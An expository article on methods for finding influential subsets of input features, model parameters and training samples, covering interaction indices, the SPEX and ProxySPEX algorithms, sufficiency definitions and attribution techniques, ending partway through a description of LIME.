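# Finding influential subsets of input features, model parameters and training samples in over-parameterized models

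## Features, parameters and training samples as sets to search

In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets those numbers from examples. A trained model turns a new input into a prediction but gives no reason for it. To find a reason, researchers often look for a few parts of the input, a few parameters, or a few training examples that account for most of what the model did. Mehta's doctoral dissertation, *Identifying Feature, Parameter, and Sample Subsets in Machine Learning and Image Analysis* (2023), treats these searches as forms of one problem. It starts from the practical difficulty of explaining the output of a network with millions of parameters, as a physician may have to explain which symptoms led to a diagnosis.

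### A dataset, a model and a loss

Mehta's main example is a network that predicts from a magnetic resonance image (MRI) of the brain whether a person has a disease. To give a sense of real sizes, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used 1,980 scans from 360 people, with half of the scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease and half from healthy controls. They cropped each scan to a block of 160 × 240 × 256 voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels.

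Each scan is a sample $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ that records the diagnosis. Tinauer and colleagues trained on 70% of their scans, so the number of training samples, $n$, is about 1,390. Each voxel is a feature, one part of an input, and the number of features, $d$, is 9,830,400 here. The parameters form a list $\theta$ of length $p$, and the standard network the study began with had $p$ = 42 million. The model's prediction for a scan $x$ is $f_\theta(x)$.

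A loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from the correct label. Training looks for the parameters that make the total loss over the training samples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The gradient of the loss is a list of $p$ slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter alone changes. The Hessian is the $p \times p$ table of second derivatives, which gives how each slope changes as each parameter changes. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which needs only the gradient. It computes the gradient on one sample or a small batch, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. The Hessian would allow better choices of step, but for 42 million parameters it has about 1.8 quadrillion entries, so methods that need it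 have to approximate it.

### More parameters than samples

The Alzheimer's network began with roughly 30,000 parameters for every training scan. A model with many more parameters than training samples is over-parameterized, and it can usually fit its training data exactly, even when the data contain nothing to learn. The best-known demonstration is a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and coauthors, described in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026). Zhang's team replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but could not predict the labels of new images. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones.

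Tinauer and colleagues judged their 42-million-parameter network prone to overfitting (fitting the training scans at the expense of new ones), so they shrank it to 0.3 million parameters, at which point the overfitting stopped. That is still more than 200 parameters per training scan, so the network remained over-parameterized by this count. But the count is a poor proxy for model complexity, as Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

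When an over-parameterized model can fit its training data exactly, it can usually do so in many ways. Suppose a linear model with one weight per feature is trained on a single patient with features $x = (1, 2)$ and must output 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). For a second patient with features (1, 0), these three pairs predict 5, 3 and 1. The first pair ignores the second feature and the other two use it, which suggests that the data may not determine which features matter.

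*Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) gives the general form of this freedom: the training data fix the weights of a linear model only up to the null space of the data matrix, that is, up to changes in the weights that alter no training prediction. In the example these changes are the multiples of (2, −1). A common way to choose is to take the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. The three pairs have sums of 25, 10 and 5, and (1, 2) turns out to be the smallest of all. Belkin's survey *Fit without fear* (2021) has the formula for the case $d > n$,

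$$\hat w = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y,$$

where $X$ is the table of training inputs, one row per sample, and $XX^\top$ has an inverse. Here $XX^\top$ is 5 and $y$ is 5, so $\hat w$ = (1, 2) again.

For linear regression with at least as many features as samples, Zhang and coauthors proved that stochastic gradient descent converges to this solution without being explicitly constrained to, provided the weights start at zero. In the example, every gradient of the squared-error loss is a multiple of the only training input, (1, 2), so weights that start at (0, 0) move only along that direction and stop at (1, 2), where the fit is exact. Weights that start at (2, −1) end at (3, 1), which fits just as well. The training procedure, including its starting point, therefore determines which exact fit is reached.

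Researchers disagree about why a fit of this kind should predict well on new data. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) found in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* that linear regression can do so even with noisy labels, provided that the directions in parameter space that are unimportant for prediction far outnumber the samples. For deep networks, which have many layers of parameters, Wilson credits a built-in preference for simple solutions and thinks that decades-old theory accounts for it. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem ties the simplicity of a single model, such as a small norm, to good prediction, and that the word "simplicity" is being used in place of a proof. Neither side doubts that many different parameter settings fit the same data, which is the part that matters for a search over subsets.

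Large language models are a partial exception because many of them, Wilson notes, are not over-parameterized. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or some 675 megabytes for their largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. As the training set grew, their models stored individual samples until that capacity was full, then stored less about particular samples as they began to generalize. Findings from small medical datasets may not carry over to models whose training data exceeds their capacity.

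A network that fits its whole training set exactly has not necessarily memorized every sample in it. It has memorized a sample if it gets that sample right only because the sample was in the training data. A network can fit a typical scan without memorizing it, since the other scans would have taught it the same answer. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines the memorization score of sample $i$ as the probability that the trained model labels it correctly when $i$ is in the training set, minus the same probability when $i$ is left out. If 95 of 100 networks trained with a given scan label it correctly, but only 40 of 100 trained without it do, the scan's memorization score is 0.55.

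Computing scores like this directly for 50,000 samples, with a standard error of 0.1, takes about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For each image, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. Judged by eye, the high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual and mislabeled examples. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which applies the same definition to scientific images, reduces the computation by leaving out only the hardest 5% of training samples and assuming that the model memorizes the rest to a similar degree. That assumption is plausible but cannot be confirmed with this method.

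### Three kinds of subset

Mehta's framing starts from the notation above and asks for one of three things.

- A feature subset $F$, chosen from the $d$ features, that is important for the task. In a brain scan this might be a region.
- A parameter subset $P$, chosen from the $p$ parameters, that goes with particular inputs or groups of inputs.
- A sample subset $S$, chosen from the $n$ training samples, that is sufficient for the whole dataset or representative of it. Subgroups belong here too, such as all scans from one type of scanner.

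In the Alzheimer's study, the influential voxels were largely a by-product of how the scans were prepared. Tinauer and colleagues' networks did best on skull-stripped scans, from which software had removed everything but the brain, with a mean accuracy of 81.6%. Maps of the voxels that drove the decisions highlighted the contour of the brain, an outline that the stripping had introduced. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 82% when the stripped scans were reduced to pure black and white, which removes the texture of the tissue.

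Mehta selects subsets of parameters for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it resembles one that never saw a chosen sample. The method updates only the parameters most closely tied to that sample, which avoids inverting the huge Hessian. For samples, the dissertation's example is the reference atlases that software uses to align brain scans. Their makers often used scans of right-handed, middle-aged adults, so results may be worse for everybody else.

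Input features, model parameters and training samples are stages of a single computation. As *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) points out, a prediction depends on the features of the input and also, through the trained parameters, on the training examples. One can write the prediction as $f_{\hat\theta(S)}(x)$, where the samples in $S$ determine the parameters $\hat\theta$, and the parameters act on the features of $x$. For example, in a model trained on medical scans, removing a training scan generally changes many parameters, while blanking out a voxel in a new patient's scan changes none.

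Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the field in nearly the same way, into feature, data and component attribution. Attribution here scores each item separately for its share in an output, whereas Mehta asks for whole subsets. Their components can also be larger than a parameter, such as a neuron or an entire layer. They argue that the three research communities use the same few techniques under different names. They also report the opposing view, that these are distinct areas which have benefited from developing separately and will continue to benefit. A common notation does not settle that question, since two problems can be written the same way and still need different tools.

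Each search depends on a choice of what counts as one item. The 1,980 scans came from 360 people, five or six scans each on average. If a patient asks to have their data removed, the item to delete is the person, because deleting one scan would leave several similar scans of the same person in the training set. Likewise, a feature can be a voxel or an anatomical region, and the same search gives different answers for the two.

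### When features and parameters coincide

In one familiar model, the search for features and the search for parameters are the same search. Linear regression predicts

$$\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d,$$

with one weight per feature, so $p = d$ and the two lists match item by item. Take weights 3 and 2 and a patient with features (2, 1). The prediction is 8. Setting the first feature to zero brings it down to 2, and so does setting the first weight to zero, because either change deletes the same term $w_1x_1$. For any one patient, then, removing a set of features has exactly the effect of removing the matching set of weights.

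Mehta also reads a feature's importance from its weight, treating a value far from zero as a possible sign that the feature matters. But the size of a weight depends on the feature's units, so a volume in cubic millimeters gets a weight a thousand times smaller than the same volume in cubic centimeters. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, add that brain maps of linear weights are hard to interpret, partly because the measurements correlate strongly with one another. These objections don't affect the matching of the lists, but reading weights as importance requires further assumptions.

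Adding one layer breaks the matching between features and weights. Suppose a small network computes two intermediate values, $h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, and outputs $h_1 + 2h_2$. It has two features and six weights, four leading into the intermediate values and two leading out. For the input (2, 1), the intermediate values are 3 and 1, and the output is 5. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes them to 1 and 0, and the output drops to 1. Setting any single weight to zero gives an output between 2 and 7. To imitate the loss of $x_1$, one has to delete both weights that lead out of it. The output weight on $h_1$ corresponds to neither feature, since it acts on a mixture of the two.

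Image networks take this much further because they reuse their parameters. The first layer of Tinauer and colleagues' final network slides eight filters of 3 × 3 × 3 weights over the whole scan, so the same 216 weights are applied to all 9.8 million voxels. None of these weights is specific to the hippocampus or any other brain region. Knowing which voxels mattered for a prediction therefore doesn't show which parameters mattered, and the two have to be searched separately.

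### The size of the search

Mehta rules out trying every subset and keeping the best as computationally infeasible for any of these searches. Each item is either in a subset or out of it, so a set of $n$ items has $2^n$ subsets. Twenty items have about a million subsets, and a hundred have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. In the Alzheimer's study, the number of subsets has more than 400 digits for the training scans, about 3 million digits for the voxels, and about 12.6 million digits for the parameters of the original network.

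Fixing the size of the subset in advance helps less than one might hope. The number of ways to choose 10 samples out of 100 is

$$\binom{100}{10} = 17{,}310{,}309{,}456{,}440,$$

about 17 trillion. At a thousand checks per second, going through them would take some 550 years. For training samples even that speed is out of reach, because an exact check means training the model again without the ten.

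Assumptions about structure can reduce the number of candidate subsets. If the important voxels form a rectangular box, a scan of this size has only about 12 trillion candidates, and the scan statistics that Mehta discusses reduce the search further by skipping regions unlikely to show a relationship. Parameters and training samples often lack the spatial layout that makes this possible for voxels. The usual shortcut is to score items one at a time, which takes $n$ tests instead of $2^n$, and keep the highest scorers. But the ten samples with the highest scores may not be the ten whose joint removal changes the model most, because some may duplicate one another and others may have an effect only in combination.

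## What it means for a subset to be influential

Individual scores can pick the wrong set of features, parameters or training samples, and one function is enough to explain why in all three cases. Let $N$ be the full set of items of one kind, $S$ a subset of $N$, and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the items in $S$ are kept. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) uses this function for both input features and training samples, and *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang et al., 2026) uses it for a model's internal components.

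Removing words from a prompt usually means replacing them with a mask token, which requires one run of the model. Removing parameters can mean setting them, or the output of the component they belong to, to zero. Removing training samples means training a new model on those that remain. The output has to be a single number, such as the model's score for one class.

Most models cannot run with an input feature missing, so, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, a method has to choose what to put in its place. This choice can matter a good deal because removing one feature can introduce another, as skull-stripping did in the Alzheimer's study.

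### Necessary, sufficient and minimal subsets

The influence of a subset $R$ is the change in output when the whole of it goes:

$$I(R) = v(N) - v(N \setminus R).$$

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines two further properties of a feature subset, each with a tolerance $\epsilon$. The definitions also apply to parameters and samples. A subset $S$ is sufficient if keeping it alone gives nearly the full output, $|v(S) - v(N)| \le \epsilon$. It is necessary if removing it gives nearly the same output as removing everything, $|v(N \setminus S) - v(\emptyset)| \le \epsilon$. The full set $N$ is always both, so these properties are informative only for small subsets.

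A sufficient subset is minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. An output can have several minimal sufficient subsets of different sizes. Suppose the output is 1 when item A is present, or when B and C are both present, and 0 otherwise. Then {A} and {B, C} are both minimal sufficient subsets, but only {A} has the smallest possible size. Neither is necessary, because the other is enough to make the output 1. Changing the output from 1 to 0 requires removing A and either B or C.

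Removing more items does not always change the output more. Suppose the output is 1 when A is present, or when D is present without C. Removing A from {A, C, D} changes the output to 0, but removing both A and C leaves only D and restores the output to 1. So {A} is necessary, but the larger set {A, C} is not. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* uses the stricter term super-necessary for subsets that stay necessary no matter which other items are added to them.

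A list of individual scores has only $n$ numbers, whereas $v$ has $2^n$ values. Adding up the scores gives the right influence for every subset only if the items act independently.

### Two items, same scores

Even with only two items, the influence of a subset can differ from the sum of its items' individual influences. This happens when the output is the OR of the two items, which is 1 if at least one is present, or their AND, which is 1 only if both are.

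| | Output with neither | With A only | With B only | With both | Influence of A | Influence of B | Influence of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two items are redundant when they combine through OR. Each is sufficient for the output and neither is necessary, so the output is lost only when both are removed. Items that combine through AND are synergistic, meaning they have an effect together that neither has alone. Each is necessary, so removing either one is enough to lose the output.

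The most common individual score is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It adds the items one at a time, records how much the output changes when item $i$ arrives, and averages that change over all possible orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}} \big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

A and B can arrive in two orders, and the Shapley value averages an item's contribution over both. Under OR, A adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Under AND, A adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, so its value is again 1/2. By symmetry, B has the same values. The scores are therefore identical under OR and AND, even though removing only A leaves the output at 1 under OR and reduces it to 0 under AND. The Banzhaf value, which averages over subsets rather than orders, is also 1/2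 for both items in both cases.

A third item makes the difference matter for the search. Let

$$v = (A \text{ or } A') + 0.4B,$$

so that the full output is 1.4. Removing A or A′ alone changes nothing, while removing B costs 0.4, which makes B the most influential single item. But the most influential pair is {A, A′}, whose removal costs 1.0, against 0.4 for either pair that contains B. A search that removes the best single item first and then looks for a partner never finds the best pair. (Greedy searches over the training samples of a regression can fail in the same way.) The best pair to keep is different again: {A, B} preserves the full 1.4 by itself, and {A, A′} preserves only 1.0.

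Ranking by Shapley values happens to give the right pair to remove here, because A and A′ get 0.5 each and B gets 0.4. With a third copy, A″, this ranking fails too. Each copy then gets 1/3, so B ranks first and the top three are B and two of the copies. Removing those three causes a drop of 0.4, since the remaining copy is still sufficient, while removing all three copies causes a drop of 1.0.

Patterns like these occur in all three kinds of subset. For features, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) asked a vision-language model what a photograph showed, and the model answered that a dog was playing with a basketball. *SPEX* then blurred different parts of the picture and measured the probability of that answer. Different parts of the dog were partly redundant, whereas the dog and the ball together contributed much more than the sum of their separate effects.

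For parameters, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looked for logical gates in a circuit, a subnetwork said to carry out one behavior, in this case completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The circuit contained AND gates, OR gates and what the paper calls ADDER gates, whose inputs add up as B does in the example. Nearly all the AND gates combined components with different functions, and the OR gates mostly linked functions in nearby layers. For training samples, the similar scans of one patient in the Alzheimer's study are probably a case of OR.

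### The output as a sum of interactions

One can write any $v$ exactly as a sum with one term for each subset of items:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad m(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

The Möbius coefficient $m(T)$ is the joint effect of the items in $T$ beyond the effects of all smaller groups of them. For OR, each single item has a coefficient of 1 and the pair has −1, which corrects for counting the same contribution twice. For AND, each single item has 0 and the pair has 1. If the items raise the output, a negative pair coefficient indicates redundancy and a positive one indicates synergy; the signs swap if the items lower the output. The Shapley value divides each coefficient $m(T)$ equally among the items in $T$. It doesn't distinguish OR from AND because each item gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 under OR and 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 under AND.

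A sentence from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress", makes a good example because it gets its meaning from a double negative. Kang and colleagues break down a language model's positive-sentiment score for it as follows:

- single words: never −0.45, fails −0.61, to −0.01, impress +0.37
- pairs: never and fails +0.70, never and impress −0.53
- the triple never, fails and impress: +0.97

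If each term counts only when all its words are present, the full sentence scores +0.44. The score falls to −0.25 without "never" and to −0.62 without "fails". Both words are negative by themselves, and only the terms that contain both make the score positive.

For their calculations, Kang and colleagues use a different expansion, the Fourier transform for functions of subsets:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, \hat v(T), \qquad \hat v(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

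For OR, the Fourier coefficients are 3/4 for the empty set and −1/4 for A, for B and for the pair. For AND, they are 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for A, −1/4 for B and +1/4 for the pair. The single-item terms are the same, so apart from the constant, only the sign of the pair term distinguishes redundancy (OR) from synergy (AND). Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise than Möbius coefficients. A Möbius coefficient for five items adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so their errors can accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average. Simple formulas convert the Fourier coefficients into Möbius coefficients, Shapley values and most other scores in use.

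Neither expansion makes the search smaller, because each still has $2^n$ terms. Recovering them from a feasible number of ablations requires an assumption about which terms are large.

### SPEX

The SPEX algorithm assumes that few terms are large (sparsity) and that the large ones involve few items (low order). It works in three steps.

1. Grouping the terms. SPEX builds 256 masks from a random table of zeros and ones and runs the model on each. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs yields 256 sums, and each of the $2^n$ unknown terms falls into exactly one of them. If few terms are large, most sums contain at most one large term. SPEX does this with three random tables, so that two large terms that collide in one grouping will probably be apart in another.

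2. Identifying the large term in a sum. SPEX repeats the masks with some items toggled, meaning that it removes them where it had kept them and keeps them where it had removed them. Toggling one item flips the sign of every term that contains it and leaves other terms alone. With one repetition per item, one could read off the members of a large term from the signs. SPEX needs far fewer repetitions because it toggles groups of items, chosen according to an error-correcting code of the kind that recovers messages from noisy radio signals. The code also tolerates some wrong signs.

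3. Subtracting and repeating. After identifying a term and estimating its size, SPEX subtracts it from the sums it belongs to in all three groupings. This can expose another large term, and the process continues until it can decode no more.

The setting that Kang and colleagues used takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 ablations for an input of about 1,000 items, far fewer than the roughly 8 trillion five-item subsets of that input. The same setting takes 21,504 ablations for 12 items, which have only 4,096 subsets, so the method is worth using only on longer inputs.

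To test the result, Kang and colleagues predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per input and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in output that the recovered terms reproduce, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On movie reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX reached 0.76 with about 100 terms, while LIME, which fits one weight per word and no interactions, reached 0.62. On reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX reached 0.71 and LIME 0.59. Older methods that list every interaction did as well as SPEX on the shortest reviews but could not run on the long ones.

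The gain was smaller on a reading test that involves counting and sorting facts in a paragraph. On inputs of 256 to 511 words, SPEX explained only 48% of the variation and LIME 43%.

People had marked the sentences needed to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than the best competing methods, by 6 to 9 percentage points. One question asked for the publication day of a magazine that had nominated a certain actor for an award. Out of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three that people had marked.

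### ProxySPEX

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by also assuming hierarchy, meaning that if a group of items has a large term, most of the smaller groups inside it do too. Butler and colleagues tested this assumption on 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They took the largest terms that SPEX had found, removed one item at a time from each, and counted how often the smaller group was also among the largest. The rate was above 80% throughout.

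ProxySPEX first runs the model on random masks, each of which keeps about half the items. It then trains a low-compute proxy to predict the model's outputs from the masks. The proxy is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, small trees fitted one after another, each to the errors that the previous ones left. Hierarchy helps here because a tree splits on one item and then on another within each branch, so it finds a pair most easily if one member already has an effect alone. The trees' simple form lets ProxySPEX compute their Fourier terms exactly, and it keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks above. An optional last step refits the sizes of these terms to the original outputs.

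For 100 items, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. ProxySPEX gives equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many runs. It is only roughly three times faster for a small sentiment model and five times faster for a larger image-and-text model, partly because fitting the trees also takes time.

Thies and colleagues object that ProxySPEX computes the interactions of the trees rather than the model, and that discarding the smaller terms reduces accuracy. Their own method also starts from trees, but it extracts the interactions faster and keeps the smaller terms. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. It can also estimate the trees' error and correct for it. This correction is reliable for scores of single items, but so noisy for interactions that they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 items, unless the budget is very large.

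### Tests on words, training images and attention heads

The test on words used an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini had to classify the statement "You should not pull the lever" as true or false, and it wrongly chose false 92.1% of the time. Kang and colleagues masked words in the prompt and measured how strongly the model favored "True" over "False". SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values for features, attributed more of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley" than to any other word. SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", all of which are typical of the original problem.

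In their 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues report a follow-up in which replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence that the set matters more than its top-scoring member. The result looks more like redundancy than the synergy they describe, because if the error had required all four words, changing "trolley" should have been enough to prevent it. The remaining words were apparently sufficient to evoke the old puzzle, although a synonym only partly removes a word, since "tram" keeps most of the meaning of "trolley". A useful control would be to replace four other words and see whether the error persists.

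A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, was right only 11.8% of the time on the same problem, but different words were responsible for its errors. One of its main interactions was between the words "you haven't yet" in the final sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives another reason not to pull the lever. So two models can make the same mistake because of different feature subsets.

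For training samples, Butler and colleagues used CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each ablation requires retraining the network, so they used 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained, each on a random half of the images. The output was the network's score for a test image's correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They applied ProxySPEX to 60 test images, six from each class.

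The redundant groups it found were mostly images that looked like the test image. Some came from a different class, such as a cluster of dogs with similar outlines that affected the prediction for a horse. The synergistic groups often combined several classes. For one car, they included a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe, each sharing a visible trait with the test image. Butler and colleagues judged these groups by eye rather than by training networks without them. They also concede that their rule for separating synergy from redundancy is a heuristic, since it labeled a group of redundant bird images as synergistic for one frog. The test shows that the method can run on 50,000 items, but it does not yet show that removing the groups would change the predictions in the way "redundant" and "synergistic" imply.

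The parameter test is the most quantitative of the three. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, blocks of parameters that pass information between words. Butler and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, three layers (96 heads) at a time. They switched off 5,000 random subsets of these heads, one subset at a time, by setting the heads' outputs to zero, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. At 1.7 seconds per subset, this took about two and a half hours.

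They then chose which heads to keep for a given number of heads, and tested the choice on the 111 remaining questions. In early, middle and late layers, the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen with a linear model without interactions, and higher than the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. Some pruned models did better than the full model on this task. Heads in the early layers acted almost independently, while interactions mattered more in the late layers, mostly among heads of the same layer. With only 111 test questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

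Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, are fairly critical of the evidence as a whole, even though Yu coauthored both algorithms. They give SPEX partial marks on three of their five tiers of evidence and no marks on the other two. Their main complaints are that researchers find the interactions hard to read, that the tests cover only a handful of datasets, and that nobody has used the results to make and confirm a new prediction.

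### When few large terms is the wrong assumption

Sparsity has some independent support. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in language models and found that a small fraction were large and the vast majority were close to zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse. A low $R^2$ on new masks is a sign that it may have failed for this reason, as it may have on the reading test, where $R^2$ was 0.48.

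Hierarchy can fail while sparsity holds. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two items is present. The Fourier terms for the single items are then zero, and only the constant and the pair have nonzero terms. A tree that looks for one useful item at a time therefore can't find a first item to split on. Butler and colleagues found that trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random five-item terms and none of their smaller subsets.

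Large redundant groups are more troublesome because $R^2$ does not reveal them. Suppose a training set contains 20 copies of the same image, and any one of them is enough to produce a certain prediction. The prediction is then an OR of 20 variables. Its Fourier expansion has over a million terms, all equally tiny except the constant, so there are no large interactions to find. A random half of the data omits all 20 copies about once in a million draws, so even 300,000 retrainings would have only about a one-in-four chance of including such a case. The recovered terms would predict almost every output correctly and assign the copies no influence, yet removing all 20 would change the prediction. Detecting such a group requires suspecting it in advance and removing all of it at once.

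## Feature subsets that explain a prediction

With input features, the hard part is deciding what it means to remove one. Take a picture of three pixels in a row, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a model that looks for a bright middle pixel with a dark pixel to its right:

$$f(x) = x_{\text{middle}}\,(1 - x_{\text{right}}).$$

The model predicts an edge if this score is at least 0.9, and it does not use the left pixel. The picture (0, 1, 0) has a score of 1, so the model predicts an edge.

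### Strict and probabilistic sufficiency

A subset $S$ of the features is strictly sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values preserves the predicted class $c(x)$, whatever values $z$ the other features take:

$$c(x_S, z_{\bar S}) = c(x) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

Researchers who study explanations with formal logic call such a subset a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation. In the example, {middle, right} is strictly sufficient, but neither pixel is sufficient alone, because the score falls to 0 if the right pixel turns white or the middle one turns black. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) contrasts this with a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features whose change would flip the prediction. The example has two, {middle} and {right}.

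Strict sufficiency covers every possible filling, so it needs no rule for replacing the missing features. The price is size. As Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, notes, strictly sufficient subsets are usually too big in practice. The probabilistic form asks only that the class survive with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr_z\big[c(x_S, z_{\bar S}) = c(x)\big] \ge \delta.$$

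For the same model and subset, the answer now depends on how $z$ varies. If the right pixel is black or white with equal chance, fixing the middle pixel preserves the class half the time. If the right pixel instead comes from real pictures with a bright middle pixel, and 95% of those have a dark right pixel, then {middle} is sufficient at $\delta = 0.95$.

Fixing features at exact values suits words or black-and-white pixels, but hardly any two patients have exactly the same blood pressure. Anchors, a widely used method, instead fixes ranges, which together form a rule. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define two quantities for such a rule. Coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule, and precision is the share of those cases that get the same prediction as the case under study. If 200 of 10,000 patients are over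 60 with a systolic pressure between 140 and 160, and 190 of them get the same prediction as the patient under study, the rule has a coverage of 2% and a precision of 95%.

### Features that matter across a dataset

A subset that is sufficient for one patient's scan may be useless for the next patient's. To find the features that matter overall, practitioners often average each feature's absolute Shapley value over the data and discard the features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that a feature's Shapley value can be zero on every real sample even though the model depends on that feature. This can happen because the calculation runs the model on combinations of values that no real sample has, and the outputs there can cancel the feature's effect.

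A model's prediction can depend on a feature that carries no information about the label. Suppose one measurement is disease signal plus scanner noise, a second is the same scanner noise alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second measurement is unrelated to the disease, so a comparison of patients with healthy people would miss it, but blanking it out would spoil the prediction.

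A saliency map gives each pixel of one image an attribution score and displays the scores as a heat map. To get a subset from it, someone has to choose a cutoff, and the pixels above the cutoff may not be jointly sufficient for the prediction. Checking whether they are requires keeping them, removing the rest and running the model.

### Ways to find candidate features

The oldest approach is occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, usually with a gray square. With $b$ as the filler, the score of patch $i$ is the drop in output:

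$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } b_i).$$

This takes one run per patch, but it gives low scores to redundant patches. RISE, a later method, covers many regions at once with random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible.

Instead of trying masks at random, one can learn a mask. Each feature gets a number $m_i$ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and gradient descent looks for a mask that keeps little of the image and still produces a high output:

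$$\hat m = \arg\min_{m \in [0,1]^d}\; \lambda \sum_i m_i - f\big(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b\big).$$

Here $\odot$ is feature-by-feature multiplication, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller subset. Zhang and colleagues distinguish methods that learn a new mask for each input from methods that train one masking model for all inputs. A shared masking model takes longer to set up but then produces each mask in a single pass.

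Gradient methods avoid removal altogether. They use the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which one forward and one backward pass through the network give for all features at once. In the three-pixel example the slopes are 0, 1 and −1. But a slope describes only tiny changes. For the model $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the input (1, 1), a small reduction in either feature changes nothing, although setting both to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline $b$ to the input:

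$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt.$$

From a baseline of (0, 0), the slope for each feature in this model is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each feature scores 1/2. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the slopes over several copies of the input with random noise added to make the map less speckled.

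LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one near the input. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as words or patches.
2. Make many copies with random parts removed, and record for each copy $k$ which parts remain ($z_i^{(k)} = 1$) and which do not ($z_i^{(k)} = 0$).
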